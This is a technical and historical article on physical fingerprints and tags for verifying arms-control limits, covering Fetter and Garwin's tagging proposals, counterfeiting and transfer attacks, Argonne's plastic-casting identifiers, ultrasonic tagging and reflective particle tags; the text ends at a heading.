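# Physical fingerprints and unclonable identifiers: from reflective particle tags to silicon chips

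## Identifying an item that the other side holds

A physical fingerprint is a pattern of random detail in an object that an instrument can read and that nobody knows how to reproduce. Examples include the positions of mineral flakes in a patch of resin, the microscopic relief of a metal surface, and the small differences between transistors on a chip. No two objects share the same pattern, so it can be used to identify one object among thousands of the same make. American weapons laboratories developed such identifiers in the 1980s and early 1990s so that inspectors could recognise a missile after another state had held it for years. Chip designers later applied the same principle in circuits called physically unclonable functions (PUFs), and some researchers now propose them for AI chips.

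A treaty-limited item is any object whose number an agreement restricts, such as a missile or a tank. The Host is the state that holds these items and may want to cheat. The Inspector checks them, usually after long absences.

### From a numerical limit to a ban on untagged items

Under a total ban on a weapon, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, a single sighting proves a violation. Under a numerical limit, any missile sighted may be one of the permitted ones. Earlier limits could be verified because satellites could count silos, bombers and submarines, which are hard to hide. The arms control analysts Fetter and Garwin (1989) pointed out in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* that by the late 1980s both sides were turning to missiles that could be moved by road, and to cruise missiles whose nuclear and conventional versions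 look almost the same.

Inspecting one site at a time can't establish how many missiles the Host owns. In an example from Fetter and Garwin, the Inspector counts 30 missiles at one base in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. The Host may own 120 missiles, or as few as 50 that it moves between bases. Inspecting every site on the same day would give the total, but it would also show the Inspector where the whole force was, which would be especially useful to an attacker.

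Fetter and Garwin proposed making exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons and fixing one to each permitted weapon. This turns the numerical limit into a ban on weapons without a valid tag. A single untagged weapon, found anywhere, then proves a violation, and the Inspector doesn't need to count or locate the rest.

Two negotiations made the idea urgent. START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons to agreed levels without abolishing them. According to Hill, Dreasei and colleagues (1994), in *Tagging RDT&E*, a report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, American officials demonstrated a tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989. The treaty adopted a much weaker measure. In the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, the "unique identifier" of a mobile missile is a production number that the Host applies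 with its own technology. CFE, the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, was to cap more than 140,000 tanks, guns, armoured vehicles, aircraft and helicopters in 21 countries. Tags were no longer under consideration there by February 1990. There was plenty of distrust, at least in Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Emphasize Verification Measures at New Missile Talks in Geneva*, from June 1989, the American push for early verification measures came from the Senate's suspicion that the Soviets might cheat on the INF Treaty.

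### Twenty thousand tanks

Fetter and Garwin's *Tags*, a 1990 chapter on CFE, uses an example to examine how much a unique tag adds to an ordinary serial number. A Host is allowed 20,000 tanks, 400 at each of 50 declared sites. It secretly adds 10%, or 40 tanks per site. The only tags are numbers painted on the side, so the Host paints the surplus tanks with numbers already used on legal tanks at other sites, making sure that no two tanks at the same site match.

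Each week the Inspector picks two sites at random and looks at about 40 tanks at each, on average 36 legal ones and 4 surplus ones. The fraud comes to light only if a surplus tank at one site and its legal double at the other both fall into the sample. There are 72 legal tanks in the two samples together, and each has about 4 chances in 20,000 of sharing a number with one of the surplus tanks seen at the other site. The chance of finding a duplicate in one round is therefore about

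1 − (1 − 4/20,000)^72 ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4%. After a year of weekly rounds it reaches about 50%.

Now give every legal tank a tag that the Host cannot copy. Of the 440 tanks at a site 400 are legal, so a tank picked at random is legal with probability 400/440, or 10/11. An Inspector who checks 40 tanks picks only legal ones with probability (10/11)^40, about 0.022. The chance of finding the violation is

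1 − (10/11)^40 ≈ 0.978.

With unique tags, one visit to one site gives a 98% chance of detecting a violation, compared with 50% for a year of visits to two sites a week with painted numbers. The Inspector needs to find only one surplus tank if the tags are unique. With painted numbers, the Inspector has to find two tanks with the same number in the same week, because a number seen at one base in January and at another in June may belong to a tank that moved.

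The advantage shrinks as the fraud gets smaller. If the Host adds only 1%, or 4 tanks per site, the same calculation gives a detection probability of 1 − (100/101)^40, about 33%, and the Inspector needs ten such visits to return to 98%. Fetter and Garwin calculated the odds of finding mobile missiles by searching territory. In their example, the Host hides 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area, each inspection covers 1% of the area, and the inspectors have a one-in-five chance of spotting any missile in the part they search. Four inspections a year then give an 80% chance of exposing the violation within two years, no matter how many missiles the treaty permits.

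All of these calculations assume that the surplus weapons are somewhere the Inspector is allowed to look, and that a surplus weapon cannot carry a valid tag.

### What no tag can reveal

Even with better tags, an Inspector needs access to the places where tanks could be hidden. Otherwise, a Host can use its tagged tanks for exercises and keep an untagged reserve in a warehouse until war is close, and the Inspector cannot detect the reserve by checking the tagged tanks. A total ban has the same weakness, but a limit makes it worse because the Host's troops can train legally on the permitted tanks and then use the hidden ones.

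Tags can keep the two stocks from mixing. If inspectors read tags at the known factories, test ranges and repair depots, the Host has to build, test and service its secret weapons in a separate covert system. That system is expensive and requires more people to know about the weapons, and any of them might talk.

The Host also controls access. Fetter and Garwin doubted that an Inspector would ever find an untagged missile during a visit, because a cheating Host would invent reasons to delay the visit rather than allow the discovery. They warned that once tags exist, other governments may accept only a missing tag as proof of cheating and dismiss refusals and delays, which are more likely signs of it. Tags also can't make up for a vague treaty. If a treaty limited the number of soldiers and used identity cards as tags, an armed man in uniform without a card might be a policeman rather than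 a soldier over the limit.

### Applied tags, intrinsic identifiers and the ways to cheat

Whether a surplus weapon can show a valid tag depends on what the tag is and how it is tied to the weapon. An applied tag is an identifying pattern attached to the item, such as glitter in a layer of epoxy. An intrinsic identifier is a pattern in the item's own material, such as the tangle of fibres in a fibreglass missile canister. In a talk at ShmooCon (2010), a computer security conference, Roger Johnston also distinguished inventory tags from security tags. Inventory tags, such as warehouse bar codes, face no malicious adversary, while counterfeiting and lifting are real concerns for security tags. The rest of this discussion concerns security tags.

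An intrinsic identifier is part of the item, so it can't be peeled off. In *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, a 1992 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, Tolk ranks such features as the most secure, though not always practical when the other side makes the item or when the item already exists. They are also inconvenient to read, because the Inspector has to come in person, at the start and again at each check, and hold the same kind of instrument close against the weapon.

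The most obvious way to cheat is to counterfeit the identifier by making a second object that passes as the genuine one. Fetter and Garwin suggested hiding features in the tags, such as an altered mix of isotopes or apparently accidental printing flaws, and checking a few recovered tags for them in a laboratory. A counterfeiter could then never be sure of having copied everything. But a Host that wants to know what it is gluing to its missiles would object to secret features, since a concealed beacon could guide a warhead to them. Fetter and Garwin therefore proposed delivering twice as many tags as needed and letting the Host take half of them apart. A random physical pattern partly avoids this conflict because its security depends on being hard to reproduce, so the Host can study it as closely as it likes.

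Transfer means moving a genuine tag to another item without leaving traces. A Host that can do this can shift its valid tags to whichever weapons the Inspector is about to see, without making any copies. A tag can be removable as long as its removal is detectable. Fetter and Garwin proposed a tag with a part that melts or changes colour on contact with the solvent for its glue.

Tags that answer by radio or cable are vulnerable to relay attacks. The Inspector queries what seems to be the tag on the missile ahead, but the Host passes the query to a genuine tag elsewhere and sends back its answer. Strong codes don't prevent this, because the answer is genuine. An Inspector who can handle the tag can rule out a relay fairly easily. For remote readings, Fetter and Garwin wanted the answer to include coded information about time and place.

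The Host can also leave the tag alone and replace the item behind it. Mobile missiles travel in canisters, which are convenient to tag, but if a canister isn't sealed, the Host can swap the permitted missile inside for an undeclared one. Similarly, a tag that nobody can remove from a tank's fender is of little use if the Host can unbolt the fender and fit it to one tank after another. Fetter and Garwin preferred to tag the turret, which makes up much of a tank's value and is hard to remove or hide, so a limit on turrets comes close to a limit on tanks.

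### Enrolment, thresholds and errors

A random pattern can identify an item only after someone has recorded it. At enrolment, the Inspector takes a trusted first reading of the pattern and keeps it as the reference for every later check. If the Host can interfere with that reading or the stored copy, the Inspector cannot trust any later comparison.

Two readings of the same tag never agree exactly, because the camera shifts by a fraction of a millimetre, the lamps age and the temperature changes. A computer therefore calculates how similar the new reading is to the reference, and treats the two as the same tag if the score is at or above a threshold. It can wrongly judge two different identifiers to be the same (false acceptance) or one identifier to be two different ones (false rejection). Raising the threshold makes false acceptance rarer but false rejection more common.

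Hill and colleagues report error rates for the reflective particle tag, a patch of mineral flakes in clear plastic. They measure similarity on a scale from 0 to 100. The false-rejection and false-acceptance rates both had to stay below one in a million. A threshold of 20.6 gave a false-rejection rate of one in a million and a calculated false-acceptance rate of about 3 in 10^22. Doubling the threshold to 41.2 lowered the false-acceptance rate to about 5 in 10^49 but raised the false-rejection rate to one in a thousand. Nobody can compare 10^22 pairs of tags, so these false-acceptance rates are extrapolations, and their exact values shouldn't be relied on heavily.

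The choice of threshold matters diplomatically because each false rejection looks like a treaty violation. An Inspector who reads 40 tags at each of two sites every week makes about 4,160 readings a year. A false rejection rate of one in a thousand would produce roughly four groundless accusations a year, while a rate of one in a million would produce one about every 240 years. Fetter and Garwin also feared that a Host might provoke false alarms on purpose, so that a real alarm would be dismissed as another malfunction.

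The false-acceptance rate measures how often the Inspector would mistake one tag for another when their patterns arose independently, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a deliberate copy would pass. A counterfeiter tries to reproduce the genuine pattern and needs only to reach the threshold, which in this case lay at about a fifth of the scale. A copy that scored 25 would pass at the lower setting. How hard it is to reach 25 depends on the counterfeiter's tools, and the only way to find out is to try making copies.

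Human judges have the same weakness. Instant-print photographs of reflective particle tags look like pictures of a starry sky. Tolk found that experienced operators matched prints of the same tag very reliably but could not detect the small variations that a careful counterfeit would contain, because they recognised the "constellations" without noticing that one had moved slightly.

### The adversary

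Tolk advised analysing the opponent before choosing a tag, beginning with motive. Motive determines how much the opponent will spend, both on developing a copying technique and on making each copy. For some systems, Tolk estimated this spending at up to several million dollars per tag. Fetter and Garwin considered the Inspector's budget and estimated that even tags costing about $15,000 each, the price of a new car, would be affordable for CFE, at some $2 billion in total. A tag may therefore have to withstand an attack that costs hundreds of times as much as the tag itself.

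The Host's access to the tag matters as much as its money. Tolk thought a relatively simple tag would do for items under constant and reliable supervision. Under an arms treaty, though, the Host keeps the tagged missile unsupervised for years, and can photograph the tag, cut up spares, practise on them and discard the failures. Tolk also notes that the parties' aims can change over a long treaty, so a tag has to resist a future government that decides to cheat, even if the one that signed did not intend to.

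Opinions differ on whether any tag meets that standard. Tolk wrote that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed reflective particle tag. More than twenty years later, Johnston (2014), in a letter to *Physics Today* titled *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific viable solutions*, saw no evidence that current tags and seals were more than "security theater", and thought that resourceful hobbyists, and certainly a nuclear state, could fool them. Johnston's judgment was broader than Tolk's, covering tampering as well as copying across hundreds of tags and seals, many of them commercial products. Tolk, who worked at the laboratory that had invented the reflective particle tag, considered only whether anyone could copy that one expensive design.

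## The item's own material as a fingerprint, from 1967 onward

The idea of using a weapon's own material as its identifier predates the reflective particle tag by almost twenty years. In the 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted a way to identify missile parts under an agreement that would freeze their number and characteristics. *Tagging of Metal Objects* (Welsko, Ballard and Meyerson, 1967), a National Bureau of Standards report to the agency, proposed recording the structure of the metal at one precisely located spot.

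### Polishing a spot on a missile

A piece of metal consists of microscopic crystals called grains. Most alloys also contain particles of differing composition and specks of trapped foreign matter called inclusions. The alloy, its heat treatment and the way it was shaped determine the general look of these features, so two brackets from the same factory resemble each other under a microscope. But the exact size, shape and position of each grain and particle differ from one spot to the next, even within a single bracket. Welsko and colleagues studied three alloys used in missiles, one each of aluminium, stainless steel and titanium.

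To make the structure visible, the inspector grinds a small spot on the missile and then polishes it, either with finer abrasives or with an electric current that dissolves the remaining roughness into a liquid. Some alloys also need etching with a chemical that attacks grain boundaries faster than grain interiors. The aluminium alloy needed no etching because its particles already stood out.

The inspector can photograph the spot through a portable microscope. At a magnification of 100, a 4-by-5-inch negative covers only about 1 by 1.3 millimetres of metal, which the next inspector has to find again on a whole missile. Welsko and colleagues suggested measuring its position from a bracket or hole, marking it with a punch, or outlining it on a photograph of the surrounding area.

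The other way to record the spot is to make a replica. The inspector softens an inch of cellulose acetate film with acetone, presses it against the metal with a rubber eraser wrapped in plastic, waits at least 45 minutes and peels it off. The film keeps a negative impression in which dents appear as bumps. The kit cost less than $5, a beginner could learn the technique in a few hours, and the film reached places where a microscope would not fit. Welsko and colleagues recommended comparing two photographs in a viewer that alternates rapidly between them, so that any difference flickers.

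The alloys tested had changed little or not at all after several months indoors, apart from fine scratches and water spots. Polishing the scratches out of the aluminium sample removed about 6 micrometres of metal. Many of the inclusions then looked considerably different, but they had kept their relative positions, which was enough to recognise the spot. The fingerprint therefore extends some way into the metal, and light corrosion need not destroy it. This depth would also make counterfeiting harder, because an inspector could polish away a few micrometres, and a moulded copy of the polished surface would have no matching inclusions underneath.

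Welsko and colleagues called their methods "foolproof" and wrote that the microscopic features "cannot be forged by man". Their experiments don't support such a strong claim, because the team compared genuine spots only with earlier records of the same spots and never tried to make a copy. Bauder of Sandia National Laboratories later started from the opposite principle, that any surface can be copied. Welsko and colleagues also dismissed deliberate damage because they thought it would be in nobody's interest. But a Host with surplus missiles would have a reason to cause it, because if enough legal missiles lost their fingerprints to apparently accidental scratches, an Inspector could no longer treat a missing fingerprint as proof of cheating.

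The agency had also asked for a tag that inspectors could hand to the Host's custodians, so Welsko and colleagues welded four metal rods into a bar and cut it into slices. The weld metal solidifies irregularly along the bar, so each slice shows a different pattern. Inspectors can use a serial number stamped on the slice to look up which spots to magnify. The slice is an applied tag, and its pattern doesn't prevent the custodian from moving it to another missile.

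### Casting a surface in plastic

Argonne National Laboratory returned to acetate replicas about twenty years later, when the Department of Energy asked several laboratories to develop tags for START. Argonne used a much more powerful microscope, compared the replicas by computer, and tried to counterfeit its own fingerprints. *Plastic-Casting Intrinsic-Surface Unique Identifier* (Palm and De Volpi, 1995) describes the finished method, which records the surface relief but not the grains beneath it.

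At enrolment the Inspector brushes the paint off a small area, cleans the metal and scratches it in one direction with sandpaper, which adds microscopic relief. The identifier still counts as intrinsic, although the Inspector has created much of the pattern. A scribed square, at most a centimetre wide, marks the place.

The Inspector then dips a strip of acetate tape in acetone until it softens, and lays it slowly along the scratches. Dissolved acetate flows into the grooves and hardens as the acetone evaporates. After 15 to 30 minutes, the strip comes off in one piece with a negative impression of the scratched surface. The Inspector throws away the first strip, because it pulls off loose metal and sandpaper grit, and keeps the next ones as the reference castings. The Inspector then covers the square with a bar-code label to protect it from the weather. At each later visit, an Inspector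 removes the label, makes new castings and puts on a new label.

Back in the laboratory, a technician coats each casting with about 10 nanometres of gold. Acetate doesn't conduct electricity, so without the gold, charge would build up and blur the image. A scanning electron microscope then sweeps a narrow beam across the casting line by line, while a detector collects the electrons that the beam knocks out of the surface. More electrons escape from high points than from low ones, so ridges look brighter than grooves. Palm and De Volpi recommended a magnification of about 5,000, at which one pixel covers roughly 0.03 micrometres.

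Nobody can place two castings under the microscope in exactly the same position, so the computer first aligns the images, a step called registration. It takes a 128-by-128-pixel square from the reference image and searches for the same patch in the new image, first by shifting the square, then by adjusting the magnification, and finally by rotating it.

The Inspector brings only tape and solvent, so no electronics come near the missile. This matters around nuclear warheads, where a Host may refuse electronic equipment for safety or secrecy reasons. However, the Inspector doesn't know the result for several days. If an illegal missile fails the check, the Host may have time to bring a legal one to the site before anyone returns.

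The laboratory work was also slow. Two full-time workers could check only about two castings a week, mostly because finding the right patch under the microscope took so long. Argonne designed an automated system to check 30 a week. An inspector reading 80 tanks a week, as in Fetter and Garwin's example, would have needed three of these systems.

### Why correlation nearly missed the copy

To test whether the method could detect a counterfeit, Argonne's researchers scratched a small gold-palladium disk with sandpaper and copied it. They made an acetate casting of the disk, deposited gold vapour on the casting until it formed a foil, and dissolved the acetate. The remaining foil had the same relief as the disk. Palm and DeVolpi had described such replication experiments as the basis of the authentication method in an earlier Argonne report, *Intrinsic-Surface-Tag Image Authentication*.

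The standard measure of likeness between two images is the linear correlation coefficient. The computer takes each image, subtracts its average brightness from every pixel and divides the result by the standard deviation, so that both images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then multiplies each pixel of image A by the pixel at the same position in image B and averages the products over all N pixels:

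LCC = (1/N) Σ A(x, y) · B(x, y)

Identical images score 1 and unrelated images score about 0. Because of electronic noise, two microscope pictures of the same surface scored only 0.95 to 0.98, even though the surface was not moved between them.

Two castings of the same surface had a correlation of 0.919, while an original and its gold copy had a correlation of 0.875, only 5% lower. Yet a person looking at the images could see the copy's flaws. The ridges, which show up as thin bright lines, were wavy and broken. Because the ridges occupy few pixels and the correlation averages over the whole image, this damage had little effect on the score. In another pair, the whole image scored 0.832, but a narrow strip along one ridge scored only 0.414.

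Palm and De Volpi therefore added a measure that considers only the brightest parts of the image. The computer sets the brightest 15% of pixels in each image to 1 and the rest to 0. For each pixel position, it counts the disagreements between the two simplified images in the surrounding 3-by-3 block, then averages these counts over the image. This average, the local-sum mean, is nine times the fraction of pixels that disagree. It ranges from 0 for perfect agreement to 2.7 when none of the bright pixels coincide.

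| Images compared | Correlation | Local-sum mean |
|---|---|---|
| Two castings of one surface | 0.919 | 0.547 |
| Original and copy, magnified 5,500 times | 0.875 | 0.900 |
| Original and a poorer copy, magnified 5,500 times | 0.669 | 1.163 |
| Original and copy, magnified 700 times | 0.898 | 0.410 |

The local-sum mean was 64% higher for the copy than for the genuine casting (0.900 against 0.547). About a fifth of the bright pixels in one genuine casting had no matching bright pixel in the other, compared with a third for the copy. Two unrelated images would score about 2.3, because their bright pixels would coincide only by chance. Even by this stricter measure, the copy was much closer to a genuine casting than to a random surface.

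Palm and De Volpi proposed accepting a patch as genuine if its correlation is above 0.7 and its local-sum mean is below 0.6. They called the rule tentative, and the evidence for it is weak. They chose limits that passed the genuine castings and rejected six of the seven copies, but they had no separate set of copies on which to test the rule. The genuine castings were magnified 4,000 times and the copies 5,500 times, so some of the difference in scores may come from the magnification. The last row of the table shows how much magnification can matter, since a copy magnified 700 times passes easily.

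A single patch is only about 4 micrometres wide, so a real check would use many of them. Palm and De Volpi gave the example of requiring 80% of 144 patches to pass, which means at least 116. If one patch in seven on a copy passes, the copy would get only about 21 passes and fail. This assumes that other counterfeiters would do no better than Argonne did in its seven comparisons. It also assumes that genuine surfaces would reliably reach 80%, and the genuine pair in the table stayed under the limit of 0.6 by only 0.053.

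### How a copy loses detail

Palm and De Volpi also gave a theoretical reason why a copy should look worse than the original. Every casting loses some fine detail, and a counterfeit has gone through more castings than a genuine surface by the time the Inspector sees its image.

The mathematics comes from optics. When a pattern's brightness varies as a sine wave around an average level, its contrast is the wave's amplitude divided by that average. A lens or a film reproduces the pattern with less contrast, and the fraction that remains is called the modulation transfer. This fraction falls from nearly 1 for coarse patterns to 0 for very fine ones. When an image passes through several steps, the fractions multiply, so a lens that passes 80% of the contrast and a film that passes 50% together pass 40%.

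A genuine surface goes through one casting and the microscope. A counterfeit goes through the counterfeiter's mould, the copy made from that mould, the Inspector's casting, and the microscope. Palm and De Volpi assumed that the mould, the copy and the casting each pass the same fraction m of the contrast, and that the microscope loses nothing. A genuine reading then keeps m of the original contrast, and a reading of the copy keeps m × m × m = m³. The gap between them is

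g(m) = m − m³.

It is widest where its slope is zero:

1 − 3m² = 0, so m = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577.

At that level of detail, a genuine reading keeps about 58% of the contrast and a copy about 19%. For coarser detail, m and m³ are both close to 1, which explains why the copies passed at a magnification of 700. For extremely fine detail, both are close to 0, and the Inspector sees nothing useful in either reading. It therefore helps to choose a sandpaper that produces plenty of relief at the scale where m is near 0.577, and a magnification that shows it.

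The weak point is the assumption that all three steps lose the same amount of detail. Palm and De Volpi argued that the mould and the casting must both start as a liquid plastic, because only a flexible material will peel off a rough surface in one piece. The copy does not have to start that way. Argonne had made its copy from gold vapour, which reproduces detail better than a liquid does. Sandia had copied a weld using liquids for both steps, and the features in its copy were visibly broader than in the original.

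If the copying step loses nothing, the counterfeit keeps m² of the contrast and the gap shrinks to m − m², which is at most 0.25. More generally, if the counterfeiter's steps together pass a fraction c of the contrast, the gap is m(1 − c), which approaches zero as c approaches 1. Palm and De Volpi also estimated their transfer curves from the copying experiments rather than measuring them directly.

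So the argument shows that a counterfeiter who uses the Inspector's own materials is at a disadvantage, but it is much weaker against one who measures the relief and manufactures it directly, perhaps exaggerating the finest ridges to make up for the expected loss. Palm and De Volpi answered that any such process would need a resolution of about 0.03 micrometres or better, which restricts the choice of techniques. Chip factories can now make finer patterns, but on flat silicon, and a scratched patch of missile skin would be harder to pattern.

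### The dispute between Argonne and Los Alamos

When one American laboratory developed a tag, the Department of Energy had another attack it. *US START TID Development Program* (Fuller 2006), a set of slides by the programme's former manager, lists Los Alamos National Laboratory as having attacked Argonne's castings. Los Alamos began in late 1990, and the two laboratories soon disagreed about how to run the test. Los Alamos wrote three reports, two of which were classified. Palm and De Volpi quote the unclassified one at length, but they give Argonne's side of the argument.

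Los Alamos found that taking castings changed the surface. A grain of aluminium and part of a feathery structure disappeared between one image and the next. Correlations between castings also fell as more were taken, and a curve fitted to the data levelled off at 0.74. Such a decline would be serious, because Argonne's rule rejects anything below 0.7 and inspectors might take dozens of castings from a missile under a long treaty.

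Argonne replied that Los Alamos had not followed the procedure. The missing pieces were debris that the discarded first casting is meant to remove. Los Alamos had also put drops of acetone on the metal and pressed the tape down, much as Welsko and colleagues had done in 1967, whereas Argonne dipped the tape and draped it without pressure. Palm and De Volpi thought pressing had bent the finest scratches during the first few castings, until the metal hardened. This fits the decline, which was steepest at the start and had almost stopped by the sixth casting. Los Alamos saw no significant change in the recorded areas of the metal and suspected instead that a thin film of contamination made later castings less faithful. The laboratories could have settled the question by repeating the series with dipped tape.

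Los Alamos and Argonne also disagreed about corrosion. Los Alamos warned that the sharp edges left by sandpaper are the parts of the surface most open to chemical attack. It wrapped aluminium samples in plastic bags and exposed them on the outside walls of a building. Argonne dismissed the results, arguing that its adhesive label would keep out corrosive gases better than a bag. That may be true, but Argonne had done no controlled environmental tests of its own. Fuller later noted that tags based on random surface features all had trouble withstanding the environment.

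The dispute over who should make the castings mattered most, because it prevented a full blind trial. By mid-1991 Los Alamos had prepared pairs of originals and copies, but it never gave them to Argonne to examine. In April 1993 it sent Argonne castings it had made itself from a second set of surfaces, without saying which casting in each pair was the reference. Argonne objected that under a treaty the Inspector would make the castings and would know which came first. Argonne started to examine the castings but did not finish.

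Argonne's concern about realism was reasonable, because a Host that supplies the castings could send two from the same genuine surface. But Argonne could still have scored the castings to learn something about how well its measures separated originals from copies.

The laboratories also disagreed about the software. When both aligned the same five pairs of image patches in 1991, Argonne's program found correlations 9.3% higher on average, which suggests that the Los Alamos program often missed the best alignment. Two years later Los Alamos sent 25 new pairs for a second comparison, but in 22 of them the two images were identical pixel for pixel and needed no alignment.

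Finally, Argonne demanded better counterfeits than the epoxy copies Los Alamos had made of aluminium surfaces. It wanted metal copies that blended invisibly into a larger metal surface, since an inspector would notice a patch of plastic. A Host would have to solve that problem, but an acetate casting records only relief, so epoxy copies would have been good enough to test whether Argonne's measures could tell a skilled opponent's copy from the original. Palm and De Volpi were still proposing that test in 1995. The only copies with published scores are those Argonne made itself.

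### Ultrasound below the surface

Weather and scratches affect a pattern inside the material less than a surface pattern, and a counterfeiter cannot take a mould of it. Pacific Northwest Laboratory developed an ultrasonic reader for the fibre-reinforced plastics used in missile motor cases. The reader sends pulses of sound into the material, and irregularities reflect part of the sound. Scanning a 2-inch square gives 10,000 echoes, each recorded as 256 successive values. Later values come from deeper in the material, so the computer can select a layer and compare it with the same layer in the reference scan.

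Hill and colleagues tested the prototype in 1991 on fibreglass and graphite composite samples from the manufacturer of American missile parts. Scans of different samples were clearly different, so false acceptances seemed unlikely. False rejections were a problem, because in some trials repeated scans of one sample differed as much as scans of two different samples. The results depended on the operator and on how accurately the operator placed the reader, especially on fibreglass. With 10,000 echoes from a 2-inch square, neighbouring measuring points are only about half a millimetre apart, so a small placement error shifts the whole pattern.

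The method also had practical limits. The pad that carried the sound into the material did not work below freezing. The sound could not penetrate the cork and other protective layers that cover most of the composite on American missiles. Nobody knew whether the pattern would stay stable for years in changing weather, and every material would have needed its own tests.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. According to Hill and colleagues, the Department of Energy withdrew the ultrasonic tag from consideration, and the Defense Nuclear Agency decided not to build an industrial version. Fuller lists the tag as one of two technologies that the government's working group accepted for START and that the Defense Department prepared for deployment. Hill and colleagues are the better source on this point because they wrote within three years of the tests and describe an October 1991 letter to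 Fuller in which Hal Undem of Pacific Northwest recommended suspending or archiving the hardware programme. The working group may have accepted the concept before the test results came in.

Pacific Northwest continued to develop the reader and adapted it to metal. *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (Good, Simpkins and colleagues, 2003) describes a blind test on five trainers, which are accurate models of the B61, an American nuclear bomb, without explosives or nuclear material. After the team recorded a reference scan of each trainer, staff at the Pantex weapons plant chose one, covered its label and moved it to another room. The team then had to identify it from its ultrasonic pattern alone.

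Their program aligned the two scans and calculated a distance between them, scaled so that matching scans should score about 0 and different ones about 1. A score below 0.6 counted as a match. All ten decisions, two matches and eight non-matches, were correct.

Ten decisions are too few to show that the false rejections of 1991 had stopped. A reader that rejected half of all genuine items would still accept two genuine items in a row a quarter of the time. The scores also left a smaller margin than the team had expected. Repeated scans of the same trainer during enrolment differed by 0.29 to 0.41, compared with about 0.1 normally for the instrument. Good and colleagues could not explain the extra variation and recommended examining the metal fixture that positioned the reader.

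The fixture rested against the bomb's lifting lugs and had to return the reader to within half a millimetre of the same place. The team left out a sixth trainer because its surface was slightly different and the fixture did not fit it. They also did not test a counterfeit.

Positioning was still a concern more than a decade later. In *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Unique Item Identification* (2016), Good, Tanner and colleagues tried to make the method easier to use with a phased array, a probe with many small elements that can steer sound electronically.

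### The resonance of a whole missile

Los Alamos took a different acoustic approach and used the whole object as the identifier. Any solid object vibrates most strongly at certain frequencies, which depend on its shape, stiffness and contents. In acoustic resonance spectroscopy, a small loudspeaker or similar device sweeps through a range of frequencies while a sensor on the object records how strongly it responds to each one, and the peaks form the signature. Hill and colleagues describe measurements on samples of motor-case material, single stages of Minuteman missiles and complete missiles.

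This approach is attractive because a Host cannot defeat it by moving a tagged part to another missile, which would vibrate slightly differently. But this sensitivity to small differences also makes it hard to get the same signature twice. Hill and colleagues concluded that the method had potential, but that repeated readings did not yet agree well enough and it was unclear how best to compare two signatures. The threshold for a match would also have to allow for repairs and ageing.

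### Laser light, magnetism and X-rays

Later work on intrinsic identifiers has mostly dealt with commercial fraud, where the scanner has to be cheap and quick. Buchanan, Cowburn and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that almost all paper documents, plastic cards and product packaging carry a unique pattern of microscopic surface imperfections. A portable laser scanner can read the pattern from the way the surface scatters light. This technique, laser surface authentication, needs no casting and no electron microscope. It still relies on the outermost surface, so on a missile kept outdoors it would have the same problems with corrosion and wear as Argonne's castings.

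Steel also has a magnetic pattern. When an external field magnetises a piece of steel, the boundaries between its magnetic regions catch on defects and then jump free, and a coil can pick up the jumps as a crackle called Barkhausen noise. The noise depends on the local arrangement of grains and defects near the surface. The jumps vary from one magnetisation cycle to the next, so a reader would have to average over many cycles to get a stable signature. Aluminium, titanium and fibre composites produce no Barkhausen noise, so the method would not work on much of a modern missile.

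X-rays can reveal patterns inside an item. *Authentication of additively manufactured components using their microstructural fingerprint* (Analytik NEWS, 2025) describes how researchers at BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research and testing, identified 3D-printed parts by the tiny voids that printing leaves inside them. They scanned 24 parts, all printed with the same settings, by micro-computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-ray pictures. By comparing voids that met set criteria, they could tell all 24 parts apart. The method requires no changes to the printer and no added code on the part.

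A counterfeiter would have to reproduce voids at the right positions throughout a solid object, which is much harder than copying a scratched surface. But the part has to fit inside a scanner, and the scan shows its internal structure. A manufacturer tracing its own products has no objection to that, but a Host would be unlikely to let an Inspector take such an image of a weapon component.

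## Reflective particle tags, from START to later optical readers

A reflective particle tag is a thin layer of clear plastic on the outside of an item, with reflective particles scattered through it like the voids in a 3D-printed part. A camera and a few small lamps can read the pattern of particles without revealing anything beneath the tag.

### Bauder's four principles

Don Bauder began Sandia's work on random patterns in the late 1970s. Tolk, in *Random Patterns and Biometrics for Counterfeit Deterrence*, a paper from about 1993, lists four principles of copying that Bauder developed:

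- Anyone who uses the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specified design.
- A counterfeiter can duplicate any surface feature, down to some limit of detail.
- A counterfeiter can duplicate any two-dimensional pattern, however complicated.
- The hardest pattern to copy is a multidimensional one produced by a random process.

Credit-card holograms are intricate, but a machine makes them to a plan, so they can be copied. Tolk noted in 1992 that counterfeits were already coming out of Hong Kong. A random process has no plan to steal, and running it again gives a different result. But a forger can still take a mould of a random surface or photograph a random print. A pattern with depth resists both methods, because a mould records only the outer face and a photograph shows the same picture wherever the light comes from.

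In his last principle, Bauder ranked patterns by how hard they are to copy but didn't call any of them impossible to copy. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), a public account of the tag that names Bauder as the contact, went further and called the tag "virtually impossible to counterfeit".

Bauder also worked on banknotes. According to the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), researchers first developed the idea for intelligence and arms control, then extended it to currency. The Council cites a 1983 report in which Bauder proposed an anti-counterfeiting scheme for currency, and a 1987 demonstration with optical fibres for the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints American banknotes. The currency work therefore seems to have grown out of the tag work, although Bauder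 was writing about banknotes six years before the START demonstration.

The two uses need very different levels of security. Tolk thought that forcing a forger to spend $10 on each fake $100 bill would probably deter most counterfeiting, but had put the figure for some tags in the millions of dollars.

Some people doubted that surfaces are easy to copy. *Fingerprinting Paper* (Schneier, 2005) quotes Russell Cowburn, a developer of laser surface authentication, as saying that no known manufacturing process could copy a surface's imperfections precisely enough. Tolk's version of the principle does not entirely rule this out, because it applies only to magnifications practical for field use. It therefore does not cover Argonne's castings, which a laboratory examined at a magnification of 5,000.

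### Flakes in clear resin

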